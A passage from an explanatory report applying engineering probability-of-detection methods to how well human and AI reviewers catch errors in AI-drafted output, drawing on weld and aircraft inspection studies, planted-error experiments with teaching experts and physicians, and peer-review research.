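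Quantile POD describes a poor case instead of the average. *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data* (Koh and Meeker, 2019) shows how to estimate it when several inspectors have examined each crack. The 5% quantile at a given size is the detection probability that 95% of crack-inspector pairs reach or exceed. Under the weld model, this quantile is only about 0.5% at 53 microns, where the average is 90%. It reaches 90% at about 61 microns, so an engineer who wanted at least a 90% chance of detection for all but the worst 5% of pairs would have to assume a crack about 8 microns deeper.

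The first analysis of the travelling programme's data defined POD as a low percentile of the cracks' detection probabilities, and engineers have disagreed about which figure to use ever since. Berens and Hovey argued for the mean, because it gives the chance of finding a crack chosen at random. In their example, five equally common types of crack have detection probabilities of 65%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 95%. The mean is 80%, so inspectors should find the crack in about 800 of 1,000 inspections of randomly chosen cracks.

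That argument holds for how many cracks inspectors will miss in the long run, but it doesn't settle how bad an inspection might be for a particular crack. In *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014) considered inspections of nuclear power plants. They concluded that the average may be too optimistic for many applications and suggested a lower quantile as the more cautious choice. Engineers can also report both, as Thompson, Meeker and colleagues (2012) did with the mean and the 5% quantile for flaws in titanium forgings.

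A hospital that wants to predict how many wrong doses will get past its doctors needs the mean catch rate. A low quantile would help it find out whether some wrong doses get past almost every doctor even though the mean is high.

### Twelve inspectors and one Boeing 737

The weld study involved one task and five inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a broader test. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on the same set of ten tasks. Most of the tasks were on a Boeing 737, but one used separate metal panels with cracks of known length growing from under the rivet heads.

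The twelve inspectors found between 22 and 77 of the 117 cracks in the panels that were long enough to see. Eleven had an a90 between 0.16 and 0.36 inch (4 to 9 mm), and the twelfth had an a90 of 0.91 inch (23 mm). They made between 2 and 40 false calls at 382 sound sites, and the number of false calls was not closely related to the number of cracks found. One inspector found 69 cracks with 2 false calls, and another found 73 with 40. Inspectors often said they would check a suspicious rivet with an eddy-current instrument, so many of these false calls would have led to a second test rather than an unnecessary repair.

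Researchers used video recordings to see where the inspections went wrong. If an inspector moved past a cracked rivet without pausing, they counted the miss as a search failure. If the inspector paused to examine the rivet and then passed it as sound, they counted it as a decision failure. The inspectors with usable recordings stopped at only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets, so search was a problem for all of them. The inspector with the a90 of 0.91 inch also had trouble with decisions, passing more than half of the cracked rivets he stopped to examine.

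On the aircraft itself, the same inspector reported 34 of the 64 flaws that the researchers listed, which tied for the highest total. The inspector who had found the most cracks on the panels reported only 10, the lowest total. The FAA suggests that the cracks on the panels did not look the way the first inspector expected. It attributes the lowest total on the aircraft partly to the second inspector's habit of staying at a comfortable distance instead of getting close to the structure.

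In the weld study, the flaw-inspector effect was small, so a single ranking of the inspectors described their performance fairly well. The FAA's results suggest that a ranking from one task may not hold for another. A doctor who is good at noticing wrong doses in discharge letters might therefore be no better than average at noticing missing allergies.

On the aircraft too, inspectors found some flaws much more often than others of the same size. Nine inspectors found one crack about an inch long, while only one found another of about the same length. The researchers fitted a curve to 49 of the aircraft's cracks, leaving out the most obvious flaws and two that the instructions had pointed to. They estimated an a50 of 4.5 inches, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 72 inches. For the panels, where every crack was of the same type and in a similar place, a50 was 0.13 inch, with an interval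 from 0.12 to 0.14. The FAA concludes that a curve based on crack length is meaningful only within a specific task and set of conditions.

People's jobs explained little of the variation between them. In a related experiment on most of the same panels, twelve qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and twelve mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45%. Wenner and Spencer's later study of 42 inspectors on a Boeing 737, *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, again found that inspectors varied widely in the time they took and the flaws they detected.

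This variation makes small groups hard to compare. The FAA's twelve inspectors had a median a90 of about 0.26 inch on the panels. A standard test at the 90% confidence level would count a second group of twelve as different only if its median were at least 27% lower or 37% higher. A change in training or equipment could therefore make a worthwhile difference that a test of this size would miss.

The choice of inspectors also affects the curve. If a facility wants one curve for all its work, AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* recommends choosing inspectors at random, weighted by the number of inspections each performs.

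### What a second inspection adds

An inspection with a POD of 90% misses 10% of cracks. Two such inspections would both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, only if their results were statistically independent. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes the belief that miss rates can always be multiplied this way as a widespread misconception.

Quality Magazine's *Variances and Human Factors in Radiographic Image Interpretation* calculates the combined performance of two people who read the same X-ray image, one for the owner and one for the contractor, and assumes that their results are independent. But both are likely to miss a crack that left almost no mark on the image, even if they work separately and never discuss it.

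The weld model gives a way to estimate how often this happens. Two inspectors looking at the same crack share its flaw effect, τᵢ, while the other three effects differ between them. The correlation between their thresholds is the shared part of the variance divided by the total:

14.85² / 15.57² ≈ 0.91.

The correlation would be 1 if the two inspectors' thresholds always rose and fell together, and 0 if they were unrelated. At the size where each inspector misses 10% of cracks, a correlation of 0.91 means that both miss the same crack about 7% of the time. If the first inspector has missed a crack, the second has about a 70% chance of missing it too. A second look by the same inspector helps even less, because the two looks also share the inspector effect, and about 8.7% of cracks are missed both times.

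| Inspections of each crack | Cracks that escape |
|---|---|
| One inspection | 10% |
| Two by the same inspector | about 8.7% |
| Two by different inspectors | about 7% |
| Two, if the results were independent | 1% |

The 7% figure depends heavily on how much inspectors vary, and five people are too few to measure that precisely. If the standard deviation for inspectors were 16 microns, the top of its interval, the correlation would fall to about 0.46. About 3% of cracks would then escape both inspectors, which is still three times as many as simple multiplication predicts.

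In this example, the second inspector finds about three in ten of the cracks that the first one missed, so Statistical Engineering's further claim that repeated inspections won't improve the probability of detection is too strong here. In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) allowed for correlation when they analysed repeated eddy-current inspections of a titanium plate, and still recommended repeating inspections.

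The same correlation puts a number on how little engineers gain from reinspecting the same cracks in a POD experiment. Suppose four inspectors each examine the same 100 cracks, all of a size with an average POD of 90%, which produces 400 results. When any two inspectors both miss 7% of cracks, the correlation between their hit/miss results is

(0.07 − 0.10²) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67.

By the usual formula for correlated groups, the 400 results then carry as much information as 400/(1 + 3 × 0.67), or about 133, results from separate cracks. The real figure is lower, because the same four people, with the same strengths and weaknesses, examine every crack. Xia and colleagues warn that treating repeated inspections as independent produces intervals that are too narrow. An engineer who did so here would overstate the precision of an estimate based on only 100 cracks and four people.

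### Would a second reviewer catch the AI errors that the first one missed?

A hospital might respond to missed errors by having a second doctor check every AI-drafted letter. If each doctor misses 10% of wrong doses and the hospital assumes their misses are independent, it will expect 1% to get past both. If the errors are like the cracks in the weld study, about 7% will.

We don't know whether AI errors behave like this. The correlation of 0.91 comes from simulated cracks, and the experiment didn't measure how much wrong doses of the same size vary in how hard they are to catch. Some would plausibly be hard for nearly everyone. A doctor has little reason to double-check a wrong dose that falls within the normal range for the drug. If the patient's record is itself wrong, two doctors who check the draft against it will both approve the error, just as two inspectors will both miss a crack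 that leaves no mark on the X-ray.

A pharmacist and a surgeon checking a letter may overlap less in what they miss than the five inspectors in the weld study, who were all looking for the same kind of mark in the same images. The pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs that the surgeon overlooks, and the surgeon may notice that the letter describes the wrong operation. In the model, such differences would increase the flaw-inspector effect. If its standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 14.9 microns, equal to that of the flaws, the correlation would fall to about 0.48. At the size where each reviewer misses 10% of flaws, about 3% would then get past both.

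The FAA's list of flaws on the aircraft offers some support for this possibility. For 13 of the 64 flaws, only one of the twelve inspectors found the flaw, so a second inspector could find something that the others had missed. A hospital would probably gain more from a second reviewer with different knowledge or access to different records than from another doctor who checks the same draft in the same way. To estimate the gain, it would need to have several reviewers check the same drafts and count how often they miss the same errors.

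## What property of an AI error could stand in for flaw size?

A longer crack is more dangerous and usually easier to find. Pavlović (2014), in *Probability of Detection as a Function of Multiple Influencing Parameters*, gives this as the reason engineers can usually plot POD against size alone, as they do for cracks in aircraft turbine parts. If inspectors find nearly every crack above 2 mm and only cracks above 5 mm threaten the part, the curve shows that the inspection is good enough.

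In AI output, an error's salience does not always match its severity. Salience is how easily a reviewer can notice the error from what they see, and severity is how much harm it does if nobody catches it. Suppose an AI-drafted discharge letter has the heading "Dishcarge summary". Almost every doctor will notice the misspelling, but it harms nobody. Further down, the letter gives the patient's dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, as 5 mg a day instead of 3 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the mistake is easy to overlook, yet it could cause serious bleeding.

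Magnitude is the measured distance between the wrong output and the right one, and it need not match salience or severity. An age of 470 instead of 47 is a tenfold error, and so is a dose of 40 mg of the steroid prednisolone instead of 4 mg. The age is obviously wrong but harmless, while the dose could injure the patient and looks normal because doctors prescribe both amounts.

A reviewer curve can't show safety the way a crack curve does. Engineers look for the largest crack that inspectors might miss because it is the most dangerous one, but the least noticeable error in a letter might be trivial or fatal. A hospital needs salience, or something closely related to it, on the horizontal axis, and has to record severity separately if it wants to weight the misses by harm.

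### What the horizontal axis needs

A property of AI errors could take the place of crack size if it met three requirements:

1. Someone can measure it before the review, without using the catch rate.
2. Detection rises steadily with it. A property with which detection steadily falls would do as well, because analysts can reverse its sign.
3. Errors with the same value are about equally hard to catch.

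The hardest requirement to meet, even for cracks, is that flaws of the same size be equally hard to detect. Pavlović studied ultrasonic inspection of the iron inserts in canisters for nuclear waste, using 20 notches cut to imitate cracks. Measured by area, a notch 5 mm deep and a longer one 3 mm deep could be the same size, 12.5 mm². The lower 95% confidence bound on POD was about 20% for the deeper notch and about 90% for the shallower one. The sound beam was not symmetrical, so it picked up long, shallow notches better than short, deep ones.

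A curve can still be a useful average when this requirement is only roughly met, as it was for the cracks in the weld study. But the average can mislead if the mix of real errors differs from the mix of planted ones. Suppose doctors catch 95% of twofold dose errors in common drugs and 15% of those in rare drugs. If half of the planted twofold errors involve rare drugs, the curve will show a 55% chance of catching a twofold error. If 80% of the AI system's real twofold errors involve rare drugs, the doctors will catch only 31% of them.

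In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017), Iooss and Le Gratiet simulated inspections of steam generator tubes in nuclear power plants to find out which omitted properties matter most. They plotted the probability of detection against flaw size and let five other inputs vary, including tube thickness. They then compared the overall curve with the curves from fixing one input at a time. If fixing an input shifts the curve a long way, that input probably belongs in the model. A hospital could make a similar comparison by fitting separate curves for common and rare drugs.

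### Why the catch rate can't define salience

Measuring an error's salience by how many reviewers catch it is circular. Suppose ten doctors check 100 planted errors, and each doctor has a 50% chance of catching each error. By luck alone, about 17 of the errors will be caught by seven or more doctors, and about 17 by three or fewer. If a hospital labels the first group "salient" and the second "obscure", then plots the catch rate against these labels, the curve will rise even though all the errors are equally hard to catch.

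The hospital can avoid the problem by having a separate panel check the errors first and scoring each error's difficulty from the panel's results. Other doctors then check the same errors, and the hospital plots their catch rate against the panel's scores. In the example, these doctors would catch about half of the errors at every score, so the curve would be flat. A rising curve would show that the errors differ in difficulty and that the panel and the doctors largely agree on which are hard.

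Item response theory, a set of statistical models developed for exams and psychological tests, provides a way to calculate the scores. It places the difficulty of each question, *b*, and the ability of each person, θ, on a single scale, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability *P* of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

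ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = θ − *b*.

If errors replace questions, this model is a logit POD curve with the ease of an error, −*b*, on the horizontal axis. A more able reviewer has the same curve shifted to the left. Estimating each reviewer's ability also prevents an error from looking easy just because the best reviewers happened to check it.

Panel scores are imprecise if the panel is small. For an error that half of all reviewers would catch, the standard error of the catch rate is about 16 percentage points with ten panel members and 5 points with a hundred. Random noise in the scores also makes the fitted curve too flat. The panel can score only the errors it has seen, so to place a new error on the axis, the hospital must find measurable features that predict the panel's scores.

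A panel of AI reviewers would be cheaper, but people may not find the same things hard. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared how well people and language models told real product reviews from AI-written fakes. Among the real reviews, the models did much better on longer ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between word count and accuracy. For people, the effect of length was not statistically significant. Both did worse on reviews that gave the product a high rating, but the correlation was stronger for people (−0.72) than for the models (−0.45). Spotting fake reviews is a different task from finding errors, but a hospital that used an AI panel would still need to check its scores against results from people.

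### Five candidates

The table compares five properties that a hospital might use. The entries are judgements about what is plausible, not measured results.

| Property | Measurable before the review? | Does detection rise with it? | Are equal values equally hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical magnitude | Yes, but only for numbers | Plausibly, for one kind of number | Only in similar contexts |
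| Severity, as rated by experts | Yes, if the experts agree | Only if reviewers look harder where more is at stake | No |
| Number of checking steps or outside sources | Yes | It should fall as the number rises | Roughly, if the steps are similar |
| Conflict with visible text | Yes | Plausibly, as the conflict becomes easier to see | Roughly |
| Difficulty, as scored by a panel | Only for errors the panel has seen | Yes, if the panel resembles the reviewers | More nearly than for the others |

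Magnitude is the closest equivalent to crack length, but the hospital must decide how to measure it. Writing 50 mg instead of 5 mg can be measured as an error of 45 mg, a factor of ten, or one extra character. None of these measures accounts for what doctors expect to see. A better measure might be how far the wrong dose lies outside the drug's usual range. The 40 mg of prednisolone would then score zero, which makes sense because it looks normal. Planted-error studies can show whether reviewers catch larger errors more often.

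Severity might predict detection if doctors checked dangerous drugs more carefully than harmless ones. But severity would then measure how doctors divide their attention, and the relationship could disappear when they were tired or busy. Experts would also have to rate each error's severity without knowing whether anyone had caught it, since knowing an error was missed might make it seem more serious.

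The number of steps needed to check for an error is more clearly connected with detection. A doctor can notice a misspelling without consulting anything, but has to open the patient's record to find a miscopied dose. Finding a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys might require both a blood result and a drug reference. If doctors completed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would catch at most 80% of errors that needed one step, 64% of those that needed two and 51% of those that needed three. However, steps can take very different amounts of time, from a moment to open a second tab to perhaps an afternoon to phone another hospital. The count also has only a few possible values, so plotting detection against it would give a handful of points rather than a smooth curve.

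Conflict with visible text is a measure of how easily a reviewer could find a statement that contradicts the error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used categories of this kind to test AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts. In one, the researchers changed a number in the abstract or introduction so that it contradicted the results, for example by turning a 2.25-fold speed-up into a 2.5-fold one. In another, they altered a claim about a figure and left other text, such as a table, that also contradicted it. For nine of the errors, only the image contradicted the claim. A hospital could similarly group errors by whether they contradict the same sentence, another part of the letter or only the patient's record.

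Planting such an error can make it easier to notice than a real one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into research papers, then asked people to judge 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A poor fit may draw a reviewer's attention to the error, whatever its value on the axis. The hospital could have people rate how natural each planted error sounds and rewrite the awkward ones.

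Panel difficulty may be most useful for choosing among the other four measures. The hospital could have a panel score a few hundred errors once, then see which of these cheaper measures best predicts the scores.

### Omissions

If a draft letter leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, every word in it may still be correct. The doctor can catch the omission only by knowing that something should be there or by comparing the letter with the record.

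Some features of an omission are still measurable. A missing allergy is easier to see in a template with an empty box labelled "Allergies" than in a letter written in continuous prose. One medicine missing from a list of three is probably easier to notice than one missing from a list of fifteen. The hospital could also record whether the missing item appears at the top of the patient's record or deep in an old note. These measures describe the letter and the record, so changing the template could change the catch rate even if the AI system kept making the same omissions.

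### Errors that only an expert would see

A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact can't see anything wrong with prescribing them together, however carefully the doctor reads. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short computer programs to test how knowledge affects detection. Each AI reviewer checked each program five times, with no description of what the code was supposed to do.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, and Claude found all five every time. The second used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude always found three of these bugs, including an aircraft maintenance rule that required two limits to be reached when either should have been enough. It found an error about company shares in four of five attempts. It never found an error in how a program estimated interest rates between known points.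 The program drew a straight line where bond traders use a logarithmic method, and the code contained no sign of the mistake. In all five attempts, Claude raised a different concern and judged the code correct.

In the third experiment, four AI reviewers checked five more bugs of this kind. The table arranges the bugs from easiest to hardest.

| What the program got wrong | Gemini | Claude | Codex | Amazon Q | All reviews |
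|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 100% |
| The start of the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 85% |
| The check on a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 75% |
| The reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 25% |
| Which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0% |

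Zietsman attributes the differences to how well each model's training data covered the rule. In the fuel program, the planted bug swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's output in all five attempts gave the swapped values as the official ones. Newer models may be accurate on rules that these models, from early 2026, got wrong.

The detection rate depends on the reviewer as well as the bug, but the results don't rule out a single scale of difficulty. No AI reviewer did better on a bug lower in the table than on one higher up, so a model that gives each bug one difficulty and each reviewer one ability, as in item response theory, could reproduce this pattern. But five bugs are far too few to establish such a scale. An AI reviewer that knew the medical rule but not the one about ships would break the order, and human specialists often have such uneven knowledge.

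Small clues in the code also affected the results. The gas-day program originally had an unused import for handling time differences. Amazon Q found the bug in all five attempts with the import and in two of five without it. The bug was the same in both versions, so a measure based only on the bug would have given both the same value. Zietsman describes the experiments as directional because they were small and used bugs chosen to test the hypothesis.

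### How engineers combine several properties

Engineers have a similar problem with tight cracks, which a few degrees of tilt can hide from X-rays. One solution is to replace crack size with a composite measure. NASA Tech Briefs (2014) describes one by Ajay Koshti of NASA's Johnson Space Center. It combines factors such as the crack's dimensions, its orientation, and the shape of the part, and Koshti intended it to rise steadily with POD.

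The composite works through image contrast. Koshti's *Assessing reliability of NDE flaw detection using smaller number of demonstration data* (2019) calls contrast the primary detection parameter in X-ray inspection. A physical model predicts the contrast, so engineers can calculate the measure without knowing how often inspectors find the crack. But the prediction is only as accurate as the model. According to Xia and colleagues, Koshti's early versions represented cracks as rectangular slots in flat plates and assumed that few X-rays scattered.

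The Swedish nuclear waste company SKB used a similar method for ultrasonic inspection of copper canister lids. Its analysts simulated the echo from drilled holes of different diameters, depths and tilts, and plotted POD against the predicted echo strength instead of flaw size. The POD of a 4 mm hole fell as its tilt increased from 0° to 12°. The curve combining all three properties had no direct physical meaning, so the analysts also drew an ordinary curve for each property, holding the other two constant.

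Pavlović found that some small holes in thick copper gave stronger echoes than larger ones at the same depth, because the metal absorbed and scattered sound more in some places than in others. Adding this local variation, which the simulation had left out, reduced the typical gap between predicted and measured echoes by about 42%.

Nobody has a comparable physical model of a doctor's attention. A hospital could instead estimate the effect of each property from review results, using a multi-variable curve:

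ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

In a made-up example, *x*₁ is the number of times the right dose must be doubled to reach the wrong one, and *x*₂ is the number of outside sources the doctor must consult. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 0.8 and β₂ is −1.5. Doctors would then catch 79% of doubled doses when they need no outside source, but only 45% when they need one. They would catch 80% of eightfold errors that require one source, so these errors are about as hard to catch as doubled doses that require none. The right-hand side of the equation therefore acts as a composite axis.

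The analysts choose the weights to fit the catch results, which again risks circularity. They need to test the finished formula on new errors and different reviewers.

Each added property also requires more data. Testing five values of one property takes five groups of errors, but testing every combination of five values takes 125 groups for three properties and 625 for four. Analysts need far fewer groups if they assume, as the equation does, that the effects add up. That assumption would fail if, for example, a larger dose error were easier to catch only after the doctor had opened the record. Xia and colleagues warn that multi-variable experiments could be prohibitively expensive with real specimens, but say they would be feasible with simulated images. Planted errors are also cheap to make, so most of the cost would be the reviewers' time.

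### A universal axis or a narrow one?

No single axis seems to work for all AI errors, because a wrong dose, a missing allergy and an overoptimistic prognosis have no common unit. Panel difficulty would put them on one scale, but the simplest version assumes that a better reviewer is better at finding all of them. The FAA's aircraft inspectors did not fit that pattern, since the one who found the most cracks in the test panels reported the fewest flaws on the aircraft itself. If some doctors are good at spotting wrong doses and others at spotting omissions, no single ranking of errors by difficulty will hold for all of them.

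When engineers can't identify a continuous measure of a flaw, they can treat the flaw as present or absent and report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, as Bismut and Straub explain. A hospital could do this for each type of error, though the rates would still depend on the mix of errors in the test.

An axis is much easier to justify within a narrow task. In the FAA's study, crack length gave a precise curve for one type of crack in similar places on the panels, but a very imprecise one for the varied cracks on the aircraft. A similarly narrow task might be checking tablet doses that an AI system has copied from the record into a letter, with the record open beside the letter. All the errors would be of one type and require the same check, so the distance of the wrong dose from the drug's usual range might be a workable axis. A composite axis could also include whether the drug was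 common or rare.

Engineers already accept curves this narrow. Xia and colleagues note that a change of alloy often requires a new study. For a hospital, the main drawback is that one curve would cover only some of the AI system's errors. If wrong tablet doses made up 30% of them, the hospital would need separate curves or plain detection rates for the other 70%, even if the dose curve were excellent.

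## Do reviewers catch larger planted errors more often?

In a 2026 experiment, teaching experts who checked an AI system's scores caught large planted errors more often than small ones, but they still missed 45% of the largest. The experiment covered only three sizes of error. Other studies of people checking AI output or reviewing scientific papers report catch rates without measuring the size of the errors. None of these studies fitted a POD curve to data on people reviewing AI output, although researchers in a field such as code review or radiology may have done so. There is more evidence on AI reviewers, including a test with 357 graded errors, but it is a poor guide to how people perform.

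### Twelve experts and 26 wrong scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026, *EduPanel*) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. It scored 12 videos about physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and gave a written rationale for each score. The reviewers were 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience.

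The experts first watched every video and gave their own scores without seeing the AI system's. In a second round, they saw the AI score and rationale for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong, but did not say that they had deliberately replaced some of its scores.

Each planted score differed from the AI system's original by at least two points, so a 5 for pacing might become a 2. The researchers planted 34 errors, at most three per video. They then excluded eight from the analysis because the experts had not clearly agreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That left 26 errors, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. The 12 experts had 312 chances in total to catch an error.

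The researchers counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the score as 1 or 2. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered AI scores that were within one point of a reference score, and counted an objection to any of these as a false call. A researcher had set the reference scores after studying the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI system's comments.

| AI score shown to the experts | Share of ratings that objected |
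|---|---|
| Planted, 2 points from the original | 29% |
| Planted, 3 points from the original | 41% |
| Planted, 4 points from the original | 55% |
| All 26 planted scores | 44% |
| 80 unaltered scores close to the reference | 10% |

The experts noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They generally agreed less with planted scores than with sound ones. If we pick one rating of each kind at random, the planted score has the lower agreement about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

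Experts seldom revised their own scores. They changed 21% of them where the AI score was planted (about 65 of 312 ratings) and 17% where it was sound. Only about 11 of the 65 revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. An expert who had scored the video correctly and then noticed a planted score had nothing to change, so the low revision rate does not necessarily mean that experts missed the planted scores.

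If a doctor checking a discharge letter doubts a dose but signs the letter without changing it, the patient still gets the wrong dose. A hospital would therefore need to count corrections as hits, and its catch rates could be lower than those based on disagreement.

### A curve through three points

The three catch rates fit a logit curve closely. If each rate has equal weight, the best-fitting line is

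ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = −2.00 + 0.55*x*,

where *x* is the size of the error in points. Each extra point multiplies the odds of catching an error by about 1.7. POD reaches 50% at about 3.6 points. It reaches 90% when the log odds are 2.197, which gives

a90 = (2.197 + 2.00)/0.55 ≈ 7.6 points.

On a scale from 1 to 5, no error can be larger than four points. Within that range, the fitted curve for the experts' task reaches a catch rate of at most 55%, so the task has no a90. An engineer with this result would conclude that the inspection cannot reliably find even the largest possible flaw.

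The 7.6-point figure is useful only as a sign of how far the experts were from 90%, because another reasonable curve gives a very different value. With ln *x* instead of *x* on the horizontal axis, the best fit is −2.01 + 1.56 ln *x*, which also stays close to the data.

| Size of error | Observed catch rate | Curve in *x* | Curve in ln *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | not tested | 19% | 12% |
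| 2 points | 29% | 29% | 28% |
| 3 points | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| 4 points | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Size needed for 90% | | 7.6 points | about 15 points |

The two curves differ by at most 2 percentage points where there are data, but a90 is twice as high on one as on the other. Estimating a90 requires errors that reviewers catch about 90% of the time, and this test had none.

Even the slope is uncertain. If the 26 errors were split evenly between the three sizes, each rate would come from about 104 ratings. But all 12 experts rated each error, and some errors are probably hard for all of them. Suppose the correlation between two experts' results on the same error is 0.3, less than half the 0.67 calculated earlier from the weld study. By the formula for correlated groups, the 104 ratings are then equivalent to 104/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 24, independent ratings. The 95% interval for the difference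 in detection rate between the largest and smallest errors would run from about zero to more than 50 percentage points. Even if size had no effect, the three rates would come out in increasing order one time in six.

Error size was also confounded with how extreme the planted score was. A 4-point error must turn a 1 into a 5 or a 5 into a 1, while a 2-point error can produce an unremarkable 3. Experts may have checked extreme scores more closely, regardless of the correct score.

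Error size was also measured imprecisely. Dong and colleagues measured each error from the AI system's original score, which differed from the reference score in 47% of all cases and by two points or more in 8%. A planted two-point error could therefore be one or three points from the right score. Like noise in panel scores, this imprecision usually makes a fitted curve too flat.

The curve in *x* looks plausible at the lower end. It gives a POD of 12% for an error of zero points, close to the 10% of sound scores that the experts objected to. So some of the 29% POD at two points is probably due to objections the experts would have made anyway. Separating their readiness to object from their ability to recognise a bad score requires a different analysis.

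The rise from 29% to 55% is still what we would expect if larger errors are easier to catch. The experts had already scored each video themselves, so they could compare the AI score with their own. Their scores for the same quality of the same video typically varied by about one point, so a 2-point error could look like an ordinary difference of opinion, but a 4-point error rarely would. The result may not apply to a doctor who reads an AI-drafted letter without first writing one, because the doctor has no independent answer to compare it with.

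### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

A 2025 test by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* was much closer to the discharge letters. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the set-up. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained an error, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had removed it.

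On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a misspelled medicine name;
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

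These errors differ greatly in the harm they could do, but the physicians caught them at similar rates, from 25% to 35%. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, so the reply that could have killed a child was among the errors they caught least often. With 20 physicians, a catch rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the test was too small to detect modest differences between the errors. Still, its results don't support the idea that reviewers reliably catch the most dangerous mistakes.

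The results cannot show whether physicians catch larger errors more often, because the four errors have no common measure of size. Four errors would also be far too few to fit a curve, however many physicians took part.

A hospital should not assume that a physician who edited a draft also checked it for errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unchanged, Medical Economics reports, while at least 65% missed each error. For every error, then, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps while making the tone warmer or shortening a sentence. A hospital that judged its doctors' care by the number of edits they made would count these reviews as careful.

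During the session, 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI system's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

### What reviewers miss in papers written by people

Researchers have planted errors in human-written scientific papers for much longer. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to the reviewers one at a time. Some of the reviewers received training between reviews.

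| Paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, before any training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The training had only small effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later looked at 10 studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

The *BMJ* reviewers' average catch rate for major errors is close to that of the physicians in the message study. The rates are not directly comparable, because a full research paper takes much more work to check than a short reply to a patient. But they do suggest that low catch rates are not unique to AI output, and that experienced people can miss most serious errors even when they know they are reviewing.

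Reviewers found some errors much more often than others. In all three papers, they most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers found about 30% of the nine errors on average, so they must have found several of the others much less often. All nine were classed as major, so severity cannot explain these differences. Even a complete comparison of major and minor errors would give only two points on a scale of severity.

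Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on problems in peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error independently, the standard deviation would have been √(9 × 0.287 × 0.713), or about 1.4. The extra spread means some reviewers found several errors while others found hardly any, so a curve from a small group would depend heavily on which reviewers were in it.

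Natural errors can be even harder to catch than planted ones. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures of one published heart study for statements that could not both be true. The study contained at least 39 such discrepancies. In one, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none.

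Of the 260 readers, 18% noticed the easiest discrepancy and none noticed the hardest. The hardest involved heart failure symptoms, which doctors grade from 1 to 4. The published figures implied that one patient had a grade of −24.8, more than 25 grades outside the scale. But that number did not appear in the paper. Readers had to work it out from other figures, so the size of the error made it no easier to see.

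Cole and colleagues could not agree on which discrepancies were the most serious, which makes it hard to rank errors by severity instead of size. A reviewer who never looks for a kind of error will also miss it whatever its size, and the readers in this study approached the task in different ways. Only 30% later said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables, although all had been instructed to examine the tables and figures. Others had been reading for the conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients.

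### AI reviewers and graded errors

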